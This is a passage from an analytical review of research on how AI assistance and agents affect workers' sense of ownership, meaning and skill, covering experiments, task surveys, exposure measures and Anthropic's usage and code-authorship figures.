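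*Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026) compared doing a task with AI and doing it by hand. Among its 408 participants, using AI reduced the meaning people saw in the work and their sense of ownership. The effect was weaker for people who were satisfied with their jobs, although they might seem to have the most to lose. Some of them may like their job for the pay or the colleagues and care little about a particular task. A good job may also give people enough other sources of meaning to make up for losing one.

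### Feeling in control without feeling that the work is yours

One response is to let people direct the AI. They could decide what it looks into and what to keep, so the result would still be theirs. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026) tested a similar approach with 800 people.

Participants had to prepare for a negotiation on behalf of a fictional aid organisation that wanted to deliver food to a refugee camp. The man who controlled access to the camp wanted his own guards to run the distribution, and wanted rations for his militia. The participants had 15 minutes to study 15 documents, almost 7,000 words in total, and then answered written questions about the case. The researchers assigned them at random to one of four ways of preparing:

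- With no AI, they had the documents and a notepad.
- With a chatbot, they could also ask an assistant that had read the documents.
- With a completed analysis, they had the chatbot and a preparation sheet that the AI had already filled in. It covered what each side wanted, where they agreed and clashed, and what a deal might look like.
- With a step-by-step analysis, they had the chatbot and the same sheet, but it began empty. It filled up as they asked questions, and they could accept or reject later changes.

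Afterwards they rated their decision agency (the feeling of controlling how the work proceeds) and their psychological ownership. The ownership questions covered whether the preparation felt like their own work, whether they felt responsible for its content, and whether it reflected their own reasoning.

| | No AI | Chatbot | Completed analysis | Step-by-step analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 181 | 260 | 206 | 153 |
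| Share of the relevant points covered | 26.5% | 28.8% | 29.8% | 33.0% |
| Effort of preparing (1 to 7) | 6.39 | 6.35 | 6.55 | 6.17 |
| Decision agency (1 to 7) | 5.04 | 5.11 | 5.12 | 5.11 |
| Psychological ownership (1 to 7) | 5.91 | 5.52 | 5.23 | 5.10 |

AI improved the preparation, and the sheets improved it a little further. People felt equally in control in all four groups, but their sense of ownership was lower with every kind of AI than without it. It was lower with the sheets than with the chatbot alone, and lowest in the group that built up the analysis themselves, step by step. That group scored 5.10, compared with 5.23 for the group that received a finished analysis, a difference small enough to be chance. But if directing the work were enough to make it feel like one's own, the step-by-step group should have scored well above the other.

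Ma and colleagues explain this with an older theory, in which people come to feel that something is theirs by controlling it, knowing it intimately and putting something of themselves into it. Someone who tells an AI what to examine next has control, but she may know the result much less well than if she had pieced it together from the documents, and she did not write most of it. She can therefore direct the work and still not feel that the result is hers.

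People in the step-by-step group felt no more in control than anyone else, so the experiment never compared people who felt a lot of control with people who felt little. It shows that people can feel fairly well in control and still lose some ownership, but not that giving them much more control would fail to help. One of the agency questions asked whether people could choose which "information or suggestions" to use, which means something different to a person who has no AI making suggestions. Ownership also stayed above the middle of the scale in every group, so most people did not see the work as somebody else's.

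Also, the researchers could analyse only 800 of the 1,712 people who entered the study. The share who finished ranged from 45% with either sheet to 55% with the chatbot. If people who disliked the sheets were more likely to give up, the true loss of ownership could be larger than the table shows.

In the same experiment, among people without AI, those with more negotiating experience prepared better, by about 2.6 percentage points for each step on a four-step scale. With AI, experience made no detectable difference. That is good for beginners, but someone who has spent years getting better at negotiating may now prepare only about as well as a beginner with a chatbot. The participants were not professional negotiators, though, and real expertise might have made more difference.

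Although people were free to question the AI, only 2.4% of their messages asked it to check, defend, correct or support a claim. The step-by-step group asked for a wider range of analysis than the others. About three quarters of those in the group who used the assistant asked for at least two of four kinds of analysis, such as working out the other side's interests or putting together a deal, compared with a quarter of those with the completed sheet. The tool's design therefore changed what people did, and probably made their work more interesting to watch, but it didn't make them feel that the work was more their own.

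### Who writes the words

Other experiments suggest that authorship matters more than direction. Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized but Unowned*, asked 470 people to write a reflection on the past year. Half then wrote three personal goals for the year ahead. The other half had to retype, word for word, three goals that an AI had written from their reflection.

Goals written by the AI scored 4.69 out of 5 on the usual standards for a well-formed goal, such as being specific and having a deadline, compared with 3.70 for those people wrote themselves. But people who received the AI's goals rated their ownership at 4.19 out of 7, compared with 6.22 for people who wrote their own, and their commitment at 4.53, compared with 6.05. In a second survey two weeks later, answered by 332 participants, 73% of those who had written their own goals said they had acted on at least two of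 them, compared with 47% of those given the AI's goals.

Chi and colleagues found that the loss of ownership statistically accounted for most or all of the loss of commitment, and that the quality of the goals did not affect that loss. They measured ownership and commitment in the same session, so they cannot be sure which came first. The retyping also makes the experiment an extreme case, since in normal use people would change or discard a goal that didn't suit them.

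Ownership fell about 55% more among people with little general confidence in their abilities than among those with a lot. Lopez-Rodriguez and colleagues found a weaker effect in people with satisfying jobs. Together, these findings suggest that workers who are already in a weak position may lose the most from AI. They may also be the keenest to use it.

Chi and colleagues point out that a goal is useful only if the person who holds it acts on it, while an email has served its purpose once it is sent. Some office work resembles the goal. If an agent plans a case that a paralegal must carry through for six months, her commitment matters to the firm as well as to her. If the agent drafts a routine letter for her approval, the firm may lose nothing when she feels no attachment to the letter. A firm that looks only at its results would therefore notice the loss of ownership in some tasks and miss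 it in others.

In *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), people did much more of the writing themselves. The AI suggested one sentence at a time, only when asked, and the writer could accept or ignore it. Each of the 176 participants wrote an email without AI, a proposal with ordinary suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", an AI acting as a writing coach. Compared with the email, participants' sense of ownership was about 1 point lower for the proposal and about 0.85 points lower for the cover letter, on a 7-point scale.

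It is hard to know how much of this difference the AI caused, because every participant wrote the email alone and the other two texts with its help. People may feel less attached to a business proposal than to an email, whoever writes it.

A second comparison in Zhang and colleagues' study is more reliable because it was between groups. Half the participants got suggestions that imitated their own style, based on a short sample of their writing. Their sense of ownership was about 0.43 points higher, which is roughly half of the loss. The share of the AI's words in their texts was also about 5 percentage points higher.

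The people with the personalised AI wrote less of the text but felt more ownership of it. That is a success if the aim is for people to feel good about their writing, but a little worrying if the aim is for them to keep doing work they value. An employer could raise ownership scores by having the agent imitate each employee while it took over more of the drafting, much as an employer could raise survey scores by making approval feel more important. Someone who wants to write might be happier for a while but would still be writing less.

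Lee, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared different ways of using the same kind of AI. Participants were given writing tasks suited to their occupations, according to Penn State. Some worked without AI, some copied and pasted its output, and some collaborated actively by writing a draft for the AI to refine. The experiment had 269 participants, according to beSpacific's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness*. Copying left people with less confidence in their own ability, less ownership and less sense of meaning than drafting first did.

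At first sight this conflicts with the negotiation experiment, where active involvement did not help. But the two studies mean different things by it. Ma's participants asked questions and the AI wrote most of the analysis. Lee's participants wrote a whole draft before the AI touched it. Putting the studies side by side suggests what makes the difference:

| Experiment | What the person did | What the AI did | Ownership |
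|---|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues | Wrote a reflection | Wrote three goals from it | 2.0 points lower than without AI |
| Ma and colleagues, step-by-step group | Asked questions and approved changes | Wrote most of the analysis | 0.8 points lower than without AI |
| Zhang and colleagues | Wrote the text and chose among suggestions | Offered single sentences | 0.85 to 1.0 points lower than without AI |
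| Lee and colleagues | Wrote a full draft | Refined it | Higher than after copying the AI's text |

The sizes of these losses are not strictly comparable because the tasks and questions differed. Chi's participants probably lost so much ownership partly because a personal goal is more intimate than a fictional negotiation. In the first three cases, people who supplied the raw material, gave directions or chose among suggestions still felt less ownership than people feel over unaided work. Writing the first version appears to protect ownership better, although Zhang's participants wrote a good deal themselves and still reported a loss.

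Giving an AI directions may do more for a person's sense of ownership when it takes some effort. Chi and colleagues cite a study by Joshi and Vogel (2025), in which using AI reduced writers' sense of ownership but writing longer, more detailed prompts increased it again. A long prompt contains a person's own thoughts, so it may count as a personal contribution to the work, whereas a question such as "where do the two sides agree?" could come from anyone. If this is right, the paralegal would feel more attached to a brief if she had to set out the argument before the agent wrote it up. She would also keep the kind of decisions that programmers kept when compilers took over writing machine code.

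The experiments also had different results for effort. Zhang's participants found writing easier with AI, by about 0.9 points on a 7-point scale. Ma's participants did not find preparation easier with any kind of AI, and those who received the completed analysis found it harder than those who built one up. This is probably because a suggested sentence saves people from composing one, while a completed analysis adds several pages to the 7,000 words they already have to read. Reviewing long agent-written reports at work may be closer to reading the completed analysis.

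### When the AI takes the initiative

In most of these experiments the AI waited for a request, but an agent may start work by itself and may do it better than the people around it. *The New Social Image* examined how an AI's competence and initiative affect how workers see themselves and how their colleagues see them. Fifty people read descriptions of workplaces in which the AI's competence and initiative varied. An AI with both high competence and high initiative could make the work seem less the human's own and the job less meaningful.

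The study is weak evidence, because its fifty participants only imagined a workplace and never had to live with the AI. But it considers how ownership in an office depends partly on other people, which the other experiments leave out because their participants worked alone. A paralegal might know that she shaped a brief through careful instructions, while a lawyer in the same office assumes that the agent did it. She would then lose recognition even if she still felt that the work was hers. The result also suggests that the problem may get worse as agents improve, since the qualities that make an agent worth buying seem to reduce the human's share of ownership.

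### From an hour's task to years in a job

Most of these studies took their measurements within an hour or two, and the longest took them after two weeks. Liu and colleagues tested people minutes after taking the AI away, so nobody knows whether their participants would still have skipped problems the next day. Over years, small effects could add up, or they could fade as people got used to the AI or learned to use it better. Some programmers handed over more and more of their code within half an hour, which suggests the effects could grow, while others asked for explanations, which suggests they could fade.

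Usage records cover far more people than experiments do, but they don't show what anyone can do without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) therefore concludes only that existing methods cannot establish whether AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

Recruited participants also have less to lose. They work for a flat fee on a task that someone else chose, and many will never do it again. Nobody in these studies had spent fifteen years learning to prepare negotiations or joined a company to write its slogans. Someone who had might mind far more than the participants did, or she might mind less because she could see at once what was wrong with the AI's version and make it her own.

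Experiments also usually keep the job fixed. Participants did a single task, with or without help. In a firm, a manager who sees that a task now takes half the time decides how to use the time saved. In the earlier worked example, that decision led to either 10 or 25 valued hours, and none of these experiments measured anything comparable. They mostly tested assistance, and none had an agent permanently take over a whole task. The loss from a complete handover may be of a different kind.

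Shen and Tamkin call for studies that follow new workers inside a real company. A large employer could run one fairly cheaply, because it rarely introduces a system everywhere on the same day. A law firm with twenty offices could pick ten at random to get the drafting agent first. A year later, it could ask the paralegals in all twenty to draft a brief unaided and to say which tasks they would want back. It would also need to include those who had resigned in the meantime.

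## Surveys of which tasks workers want to keep

Recent surveys ask workers about one task at a time, because researchers can't learn which work people would be sorry to lose by asking only about the job as a whole. A nurse who says her job is meaningful may be thinking of her patients, so the hospital can't tell from her answer whether she wants to keep writing up their records. One nurse surveyed for *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, but found recording patients' medical information and vital signs less meaningful.

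Researchers usually start with the task descriptions in O\*NET, keep those that people can do on a computer, and show each participant some tasks from their own occupation. Participants confirm that they know each task and then rate it. Everyone in an occupation therefore judges the same list, and researchers can compare a hospital task with one in a bank. But O\*NET describes jobs largely as they were before agents arrived, so participants can't say whether they like newer tasks such as checking an agent's drafts. The descriptions are also short, so two people who rate the same one may have quite different work in mind.

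### What 1,500 workers would hand over

For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks between January and May 2025. Participants first talked about their work in a short recorded interview. For each task, they rated how much they enjoyed it and how worried they would be about losing their job if AI could do it. They then rated how much they would want an AI to do the task for them, assuming it could do it completely, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

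The average answer was above 3 for 46.1% of the tasks, but for only 17.1% of those in arts, design and media. One participant from that sector wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious, but added, "No content creation." Few tasks had averages near either end of the scale, with about 7% at 4 or more and about 6% at 2 or less. The middle of the scale, 3, means "moderately", so workers would still like AI to do part of many tasks that averaged below 3.

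When workers rated a task 3 or higher, the survey asked why. In 69% of cases they said that automating it would free their time for higher-value work. They called the task repetitive in 47% of cases and stressful in 26%. Whether the freed time goes to higher-value work depends on the employer, who may use it for something else.

People were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) and tasks whose automation made them fear for their jobs (−0.22). These correlations are similar in size, so wanting to keep a task is an imperfect sign of valuing it. Someone may hold on to a dull report because being the only person who can produce it makes her job safer, and she might gladly give it up if her employer promised that nobody would lose a job.

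Workers with more than ten years' experience wanted slightly more automation (by 0.23 points) than those with one or two years, although we might expect them to be the most attached to their tasks. They may feel more secure, or just have done the boring parts more often.

The task alone is a poor predictor of what a particular worker wants. Shao and colleagues estimated that differences between tasks accounted for only 5% of the variation in answers, after adjusting for people's backgrounds and attitudes to AI. Most of the rest came from people disagreeing about the same task, or from chance. Each task had at most about eight ratings, so by a rough calculation its average would correlate at only about 0.3 with the average from a new group of workers. The share was 40% in a subset of 238 tasks, but the researchers had selected those tasks partly because people agreed about them.

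The survey is therefore better at showing broad patterns, such as the reluctance of people in the arts to hand tasks to AI, than at ranking individual tasks. A law firm could not use it to find out whether its own paralegal wants to keep drafting.

### The Human Agency Scale

Workers also rated how large a part a person would have to play if AI assisted with the task. For this Shao and colleagues devised the Human Agency Scale:

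- H1: the agent handles the task entirely on its own.
- H2: the agent needs minimal human input to perform at its best.
- H3: the agent and the person are equal partners, and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the agent needs human input to complete the task successfully.
- H5: the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

Using the same scale, 52 AI experts judged how much human involvement each task required with the AI of early 2025, with at least two experts rating each task. Workers chose a higher level of involvement than the experts on 47.5% of tasks, the same level on 26.9%, and a lower level on about a quarter. H3 was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editors were the only occupation to choose mostly H5. The experts rated 16 occupations mostly at H1, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents.

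Shao and colleagues treat the workers' answers as the level of involvement workers want. But workers were asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", which is about what AI can do. A worker who wants to be rid of a task but doesn't trust AI with it would choose H4, while one who loves a task but thinks AI could do it alone would have to choose H1.

The 47.5% therefore shows that workers and experts disagreed about how much help AI needs, but it may not show that workers want a larger role. Distrust probably explains a good part of the gap, since 28% of participants voiced worries about AI in their interviews, most often that it would be inaccurate or unreliable. If so, the gap should shrink as agents improve, even if nobody's wishes change.

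### What is wanted, feasible and funded

The experts also rated how well current AI could do each task. Combining this with the workers' wishes gives four zones:

| | AI rated capable | AI rated less capable |
|---|---|---|
| Workers want to hand it over | "Green light" | "R&D opportunity" |
| Workers want to keep it | "Red light" | "Low priority" |

About 43% of tasks fell in the green-light zone, where workers wanted to hand the task over and experts considered AI capable of it. Another 32% fell in the red-light zone, where experts considered AI capable but workers did not want to hand the task over. Workers' wishes and AI capability were only weakly correlated (0.17), with experts rating AI slightly more capable at the tasks workers wanted to hand over. Noise in the ratings may hide a stronger link.

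These findings are from early 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then. As AI improves, tasks move from the right-hand column to the left. This helps workers who want to hand off a tedious task in the opportunity zone, but it also moves tasks that workers want to keep from "low priority" to "red light". Some people still had a task they valued in 2025 only because no AI could do it.

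To see where money was going, Shao and colleagues had a language model match companies backed by Y Combinator, a large start-up investor, to the tasks their products might do. They found that 41% of the matches were to tasks in the red-light or low-priority zones. The researchers call this a critical mismatch, but the average number of companies per task did not differ significantly between the zones, and red-light tasks alone made up 32% of all tasks. So 41% is roughly what we would expect if start-ups ignored workers' wishes. On these figures, start-ups seem to favour neither the tasks workers want to lose nor the ones they want to keep.

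### Whether the exposed tasks are the enjoyable ones

Ranjit and colleagues started instead with the tasks that AI is likely to affect and asked how people feel about them. They recruited 202 US workers to rate 171 tasks in 22 occupations. Each task had at least three raters who knew it very well. They answered 33 questions about it, such as whether it felt pointless, called for new ideas or helped them build relationships.

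A sample of 171 tasks covers only a small part of the economy. The researchers therefore prompted GPT-4o to answer as a worker in each occupation would, which gave them ratings for 10,131 tasks in 512 occupations. Their main results compare the model's ratings of 3,179 tasks with high AI exposure and 2,349 with lower exposure, all of them done mainly on a computer. Seven questions showed a clear difference:

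| What the task involves | Exposed tasks compared with less exposed ones (points on a five-point scale) |
|---|---|
| New ideas or creativity | +0.29 |
| Feeling happy or positive | +0.13 |
| Freedom in how to do it | +0.11 |
| Feeling socially supported | −0.11 |
| Building relationships | −0.15 |
| Awareness of emotions | −0.21 |
| Contact in person | −0.23 |

Typical examples of the exposed and creative tasks are drafting a first layout, for an art director, and tabulating the probability of fire, for an actuary. Counselling a student is typical of the less exposed tasks.

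These differences are small. A gap of 0.13 points would result if about one exposed task in eight scored a full point higher for happiness and the rest scored the same. Differences on the other 26 questions did not meet the researchers' threshold of a statistically significant difference of at least 0.1 points. Those questions included whether the task felt meaningful or worthwhile and whether it gave a sense of accomplishment. So the exposed tasks seemed somewhat more pleasant and creative, but not clearly more meaningful.

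Ranjit and colleagues conclude that a central risk of AI is "mass demoralization" rather than mass unemployment, meaning that people lose meaning and ownership in their daily work. As AI produces more of the first versions, the visibly creative steps can start to feel machine-made, and what people add afterwards may be rushed and hard for others to recognise. Maya, the copywriter who now checks a machine's slogans, would be an example. The survey did not measure demoralisation, because it covered how tasks feel and did not follow anyone through a handover. It suggests which tasks may go, but evidence on how people feel afterwards has to come from elsewhere, such as the experiments on ownership.

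The study also compared workers' views of what an AI system for these tasks should be like with those of 197 AI developers. Workers wanted it to be straightforward, tolerant and practical, while developers put more weight on politeness, strictness and imagination. Both groups wanted it to adapt to the individual and to be open to challenge. If developers misjudge how workers want an AI to behave, they may also misjudge which tasks to leave alone, though that inference goes beyond these results.

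### Measuring exposure with patents

The comparison depends on sorting tasks correctly into more and less exposed. Ranjit and colleagues used a measure from *The potential impact of AI innovations on US occupations* (Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia, 2024), which compares tasks with 24,758 AI patents filed in the US between 2015 and 2022. A language model converts each task description and each patent's title and summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A task's score is its similarity to the closest patent. In the comparison, tasks with scores in the top quarter count as exposed.

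Similar wording in a task description and a patent is weak evidence that an AI can do the task. For operators of computer-controlled machine tools, for instance, the best match the method found across all their tasks was between entering new specifications into their machines' programs and a patent for recording changes to network equipment on a blockchain.

The patents also stop in 2022, just as chatbots were becoming widely useful. Septiandri and colleagues rank proofreaders among the 20 least affected occupations, while Shao's experts thought AI could already do most proofreading tasks alone. The researchers acknowledge that companies never build some of the systems they patent, that they don't patent everything they build, and that patented inventions take time to spread.

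Another measure gives a somewhat different picture. Fenoaltea, Mazzilli and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the money*, used a language model to judge which occupations AI start-ups with at least $500,000 in funding were building products for. General office clerks scored highest. Their tasks, such as filing and copying records, are much closer to the dull work people traditionally expect machines to take first. Data scientists and market researchers also scored high, while judges and paediatric surgeons scored low.

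Fenoaltea and colleagues scored whole occupations, so their measure can't directly replace the patents in a comparison of tasks. The expert ratings from Shao's survey could replace them, and might well change the result, because the experts rated AI as slightly more capable at the tasks people wanted to give up. Until someone repeats the comparison with a better measure, it is uncertain whether AI will take over the enjoyable tasks first.

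### Ratings from a simulated worker

The other weakness is that GPT-4o stood in for most of the workers. Ranjit and colleagues tested whether it was a good substitute. Its ratings differed from those of real workers by 1.1 points on average, only slightly more than real workers differed from one another. Adding it to the panel as an extra rater raised a standard measure of agreement from 0.63 to 0.74.

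The researchers then tested this result by shuffling the model's ratings among the tasks. Adding the shuffled ratings still raised agreement by 0.079, compared with 0.108 for the real ones. Adding any rater with a similar spread of answers would therefore have produced nearly three quarters of the improvement. The remainder shows that the model follows workers' opinions to some extent.

A more useful check compared exposed and less exposed tasks using only the human ratings of the 171 tasks. Six of the seven differences were in the same direction, but the largest, creativity, was not. Ranjit and colleagues suggest that the workers underestimated how novel their tasks were and that the model captured finer distinctions. But the study's aim was to learn how workers see their own tasks, so the workers' ratings should take precedence where the two disagree. The findings on happiness, freedom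 and human contact are therefore better supported than the finding on creativity.

GPT-4o also tended to rate work more favourably than the people doing it. On a scale from 0 to 4, it rated the pointlessness of drafting wills and contracts at 0, compared with 1.93 from the human raters. It rated the value of planning a piece of creative writing at 3.8, compared with their 2.0.

Even if GPT-4o's simulated ratings were right on average, they could be related to the patent scores because of how the tasks are worded, whatever the work is like. Both measures start from the same short task description. A description full of words like "design" and "develop" may resemble a patent and also lead a language model to rate the task as creative. Real workers know the task behind the description, so their ratings should depend less on the wording.

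### Tasks that feel pointless

*Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* also reports on 202 workers and 171 tasks. The workers are almost certainly the same people as in Ranjit's study, because the average age, gender split and employment figures all match, and the papers share two authors. The papers should therefore count as two analyses of one survey, and agreement between them is not independent confirmation. One advantage of the later paper is that it uses only human answers, with 620 task ratings.

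To measure how pointless a task feels, the researchers drew on Graeber and asked workers how far they agreed with five statements:

- The task feels pointless.
- Nothing important would change if they stopped doing it.
- It does not contribute to the organisation's goals.
- They would be embarrassed to explain it to someone outside their field.
- They do it only to satisfy bureaucracy or appearances.

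People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, so the researchers combined all five into a single pointlessness score. Each increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are, went with a 0.39-point rise in workers' desire to hand the task to AI on the five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.48). That desire would be 0.78 points higher for a task one standard deviation above the average than for a task one below, which is less than the step from "moderately" to "a lot". Workers also thought pointless tasks needed less human involvement, by 0.22 points per standard deviation.

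The analysis adjusts for which task people were rating, so the result largely reflects differences between people who do the same task. Someone who finds loan applications more pointless than her colleagues do also tends to be keener to hand them over. This fits Shao's finding that ratings vary far more between people than between tasks. However, each person gave both ratings in the same survey, and someone who is fed up with work in general might score high on both.

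The tasks that felt most pointless were mainly routine or administrative, such as processing loan applications. Those that felt least pointless involved decisions and other people, such as planning a fundraising event. Preparing, drafting and reviewing legal documents was among the tasks that felt more pointless. The paralegal who loves to draft may therefore be in a minority, and a firm that relied on the average opinion of its legal staff could take away her favourite task while believing it was helping them all.

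### Wanting to lose the dull tasks and losing the good ones

AI can be best at the tasks workers like and worse at the dull ones they want to hand over. A nurse might rather give up recording vital signs than interpreting test results, but somebody may still have to stand at the bedside to take the readings, while the test results are already on a screen. Writing and design likewise produce text and images, which current AI systems are best at making. Some tedious tasks remain because they involve a phone call or an old system that no agent can access.

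Suppose a hypothetical job has ten dull tasks and ten enjoyable ones, and AI can do five of the dull tasks and six of the enjoyable ones. If the employee chooses, she hands over the five dull tasks and keeps all ten enjoyable ones. If the firm hands over everything the same AI can do, she keeps five dull tasks and only four enjoyable ones, even though her wishes haven't changed.

Now suppose AI is slightly better at dull work and can do six of the dull tasks and five of the enjoyable ones. If the firm again hands over everything it can, she still loses half of the tasks she enjoys. The concern about valued work therefore does not depend on whether a better measure of exposure would confirm Ranjit's small differences. It requires only that AI can do many of the tasks people like, as Shao's red-light zone suggests, and that someone other than the worker decides what to hand over. According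 to Ranjit and colleagues, managers, vendors and technical teams usually make that decision.

### Skill risks when an agent assists

Many workers in Shao's survey expected to work with AI as equal partners. That would keep them involved in their tasks, but they could still lose their skills. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, tried to anticipate such risks. They gave a language model, GPT-4o-mini, descriptions of 2,078 O\*NET tasks and asked for up to five ways an AI agent could cause harm in each. The model generated 8,356 scenarios and labelled each by the severity of the harm and by whether the agent assisted or replaced a worker.

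La Malfa and colleagues classed 1,782 scenarios (21.3%) as eroded capability. Most of these (1,420) were about people who stop questioning or checking what the agent produces. The model rated 79% of the erosion scenarios as "limited" in severity. In 97% of them, the agent was assisting a person. The researchers conclude from this that assistance is not inherently safe.

That conclusion is reasonable, and the experiments with programmers and fraction problems support it. But the 97% partly follows from the definitions. If an agent fully replaces the worker, the task no longer has a worker whose checking could get worse. The worker may still lose the skill, as AccComp's accountants did after software took over their calculations, but a scenario about the automated task is unlikely to include that loss. The figure therefore does not show that full automation is safer for people's skills.

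The 21.3% is a share of the harms a model listed, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of the harm from workplace agents is lost skill. A model asked for five ways to get hurt in a kitchen may list a burn, a cut, a fall, an electric shock and a gas leak. Each is a fifth of the list, although cuts are far more common than gas leaks. The list depends on what people have written about kitchens, and a different prompt or model could produce different proportions. La Malfa and colleagues warn against reading their figures as estimates of how often these harms occur.

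Asking workers about the scenarios does not solve this. Forty-five people each rated ten scenarios from their own occupation and gave them an average of 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility, but a plausible scenario can still be rare. They also saw only about 100 different scenarios, ten for each of ten occupations, which is just over 1% of the total.

The scenarios are more useful as a list of things to test. A law firm worried that its staff have stopped reading the agent's drafts could put a known error into a few of them and count how many of those errors the staff correct.

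## Records of what AI has taken over and what happened to skill

Records of behaviour can show which tasks people have already brought to AI, how much of a company's work its agents now do, and how well professionals perform when the AI is off. Surveys and imagined scenarios depend instead on what people, or language models, think would happen.

### What would remain if AI kept the tasks people bring to it

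Anthropic publishes an Economic Index based on samples of how people use its Claude models. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) used conversations from November 2025 to work out how much skill jobs would require without the tasks people bring to Claude.

The calculation uses years of schooling as a stand-in for skill. O\*NET doesn't give a figure for each task, so Anthropic estimated one:

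1. A language model turned each task description into a list of numbers, as in the patent measure of AI exposure.
2. A statistical model used these numbers to learn which descriptions go with occupations that require a lot of schooling.
3. That model then predicted the schooling for each task separately, so a task could score higher than its occupation. Legal secretaries need about 12 years of schooling, but searching databases for laws and decisions relevant to a case scored 17.7, because lawyers and paralegals do similar things.
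4. Anthropic counted a task as covered if it passed a threshold of 15 conversations, in a sample of a million.

The covered tasks averaged 14.4 years of education, equivalent to a two-year college degree, compared with 13.2 for all tasks in the economy. Removing the covered tasks would lower the average for the rest, but not necessarily by the full gap of 1.2 years. If they made up a quarter of all work, the average would fall by 0.4 years to 12.8. This would deskill the jobs rather than the people who do them.

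Technical writers, who produce manuals and similar documents, are one of the occupations that would lose skilled work. Anthropic gives scores for four of their tasks:

| Task | Predicted schooling (years) | Covered by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing developments in a field to see what needs revising | 18.7 | Yes |
| Reviewing published materials and recommending changes | 16.4 | Yes |
| Drawing sketches to illustrate material | 13.6 | No |
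| Observing production and experiments | 13.5 | No |

If these four tasks were the whole job and took equal time, removing the two that Claude covers would lower the average from 15.55 years to 13.55. Travel agents would also lose skilled work, because Claude covers planning and selling tours (13.5 years) and leaves them printing tickets (12.0) and collecting payments (11.5).

The effect runs the other way for real estate managers. Claude covers keeping sales records (12.8) and comparing rents with the market (12.6), while the managers still secure loans, negotiate with architecture firms and meet boards. Anthropic notes that Autor and Thompson's theory might then predict fewer but better-paid real estate managers, and more but worse-paid technical writers and travel agents. It adds that schooling is not the same as expertise, since connecting wires to a circuit breaker takes an electrician's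 expertise but scores low on schooling.

Schooling, like expertise, is a poor guide to what people value in their work. A technical writer who loves watching experiments and hates revising manuals would be happier in the less skilled version of the job.

The scores are rough. They depend on the wording of short task descriptions, and 18.7 years seems too high for something technical writers do routinely, since a college degree takes about 16.

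A more serious problem is that the calculation removes a task from the job once it appears in the data often enough. Anthropic classed 52% of the conversations as augmentation, where the user had not handed the task over completely, and 45% as automation. More than half of the conversations weren't for work, with 19% for coursework and 35% personal. A few law students asking about court decisions could therefore help make legal research count as covered. Claude also failed at about a third of the college-level tasks. Anthropic suggests that skilled professionals might become more valuable as judges of Claude's work, because Claude does worst on the hardest tasks people give it.

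Counting tasks can overstate or understate how much of a job AI could do, because some tasks take much longer than others. A separate measure in the same report estimates how much of a working day Claude could complete successfully. Claude covers half of microbiologists' tasks, but not the laboratory research that takes most of their time. The few radiologists' tasks it covers include interpreting images and writing reports, which fill most of their day.

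In its shorter summary of the report, Anthropic says it is "not necessarily predicting" this deskilling, because the labour market might adjust in ways the calculation leaves out. For instance, a firm might give its technical writers new and harder work. The figures are best read as describing where Claude was useful in late 2025, mostly in the parts of people's jobs that require more education.

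Neither of the two later editions lists an updated calculation among its main findings. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that almost all the tasks in its February sample had appeared in earlier ones. The share of jobs in which people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks stayed at about 49%. The set of covered tasks had barely changed, so the 1.2-year gap probably hadn't changed much either. The schooling needed to understand people's prompts fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years as more casual users arrived, but this measures how people write to Claude and can't be compared with the 14.4 years for the tasks.

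The June edition suggests that it may become more realistic to assume AI removes a task entirely. Anthropic compared its chat products with Claude Code, an agent built mainly for programming. When people produced a blog post or article, the typical conversation in the chat products had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session had one human prompt. Across all conversations, people gave Claude more freedom to decide in Claude Code, by 0.37 points on a five-point scale, and about two thirds of this difference came from delegating more of the same kinds of task. Someone who goes through 13 rounds is still doing some of the writing, or at least a lot of editing, which is hard to say of someone who types one prompt.

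### How far one company has gone

Anthropic has handed over more of its own work to AI than most companies have. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), a French trade-press article, reports that Claude now writes 90% of its own code. The article is about Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public. Infobae's report on the filing says Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

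These figures measure who produced the code, not how much coding people have given up. Suppose an engineer wrote 100 lines a day by hand in 2024 and now contributes 4,500. If Claude writes 90% of them, the engineer still writes 450, more than four times as many as before. That is hard to believe, so Claude's true share is probably well above 90%. But even at 98%, the engineer would be writing about as much as in 2024. AI's share of output can therefore rise greatly without anyone losing the work, and only a record of how engineers spend their hours would show whether they have lost it.

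In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it is much less certain than a count of code. The rater has to decide what counts as leading a project when a person chose the question, an agent ran the experiments and both interpreted the results.

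Anthropic sells the product these figures describe and published them shortly before selling its shares, so it has an obvious interest in showing that Claude can do a lot. A company can face legal consequences for misleading investors in a registration statement, which is a reason to take the code figure more seriously than ordinary marketing. That reason doesn't apply to the research figure.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on what employees do instead. By August 2026, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to see what the agents were doing and by monitoring them as they worked, which the researchers call "meta-work".

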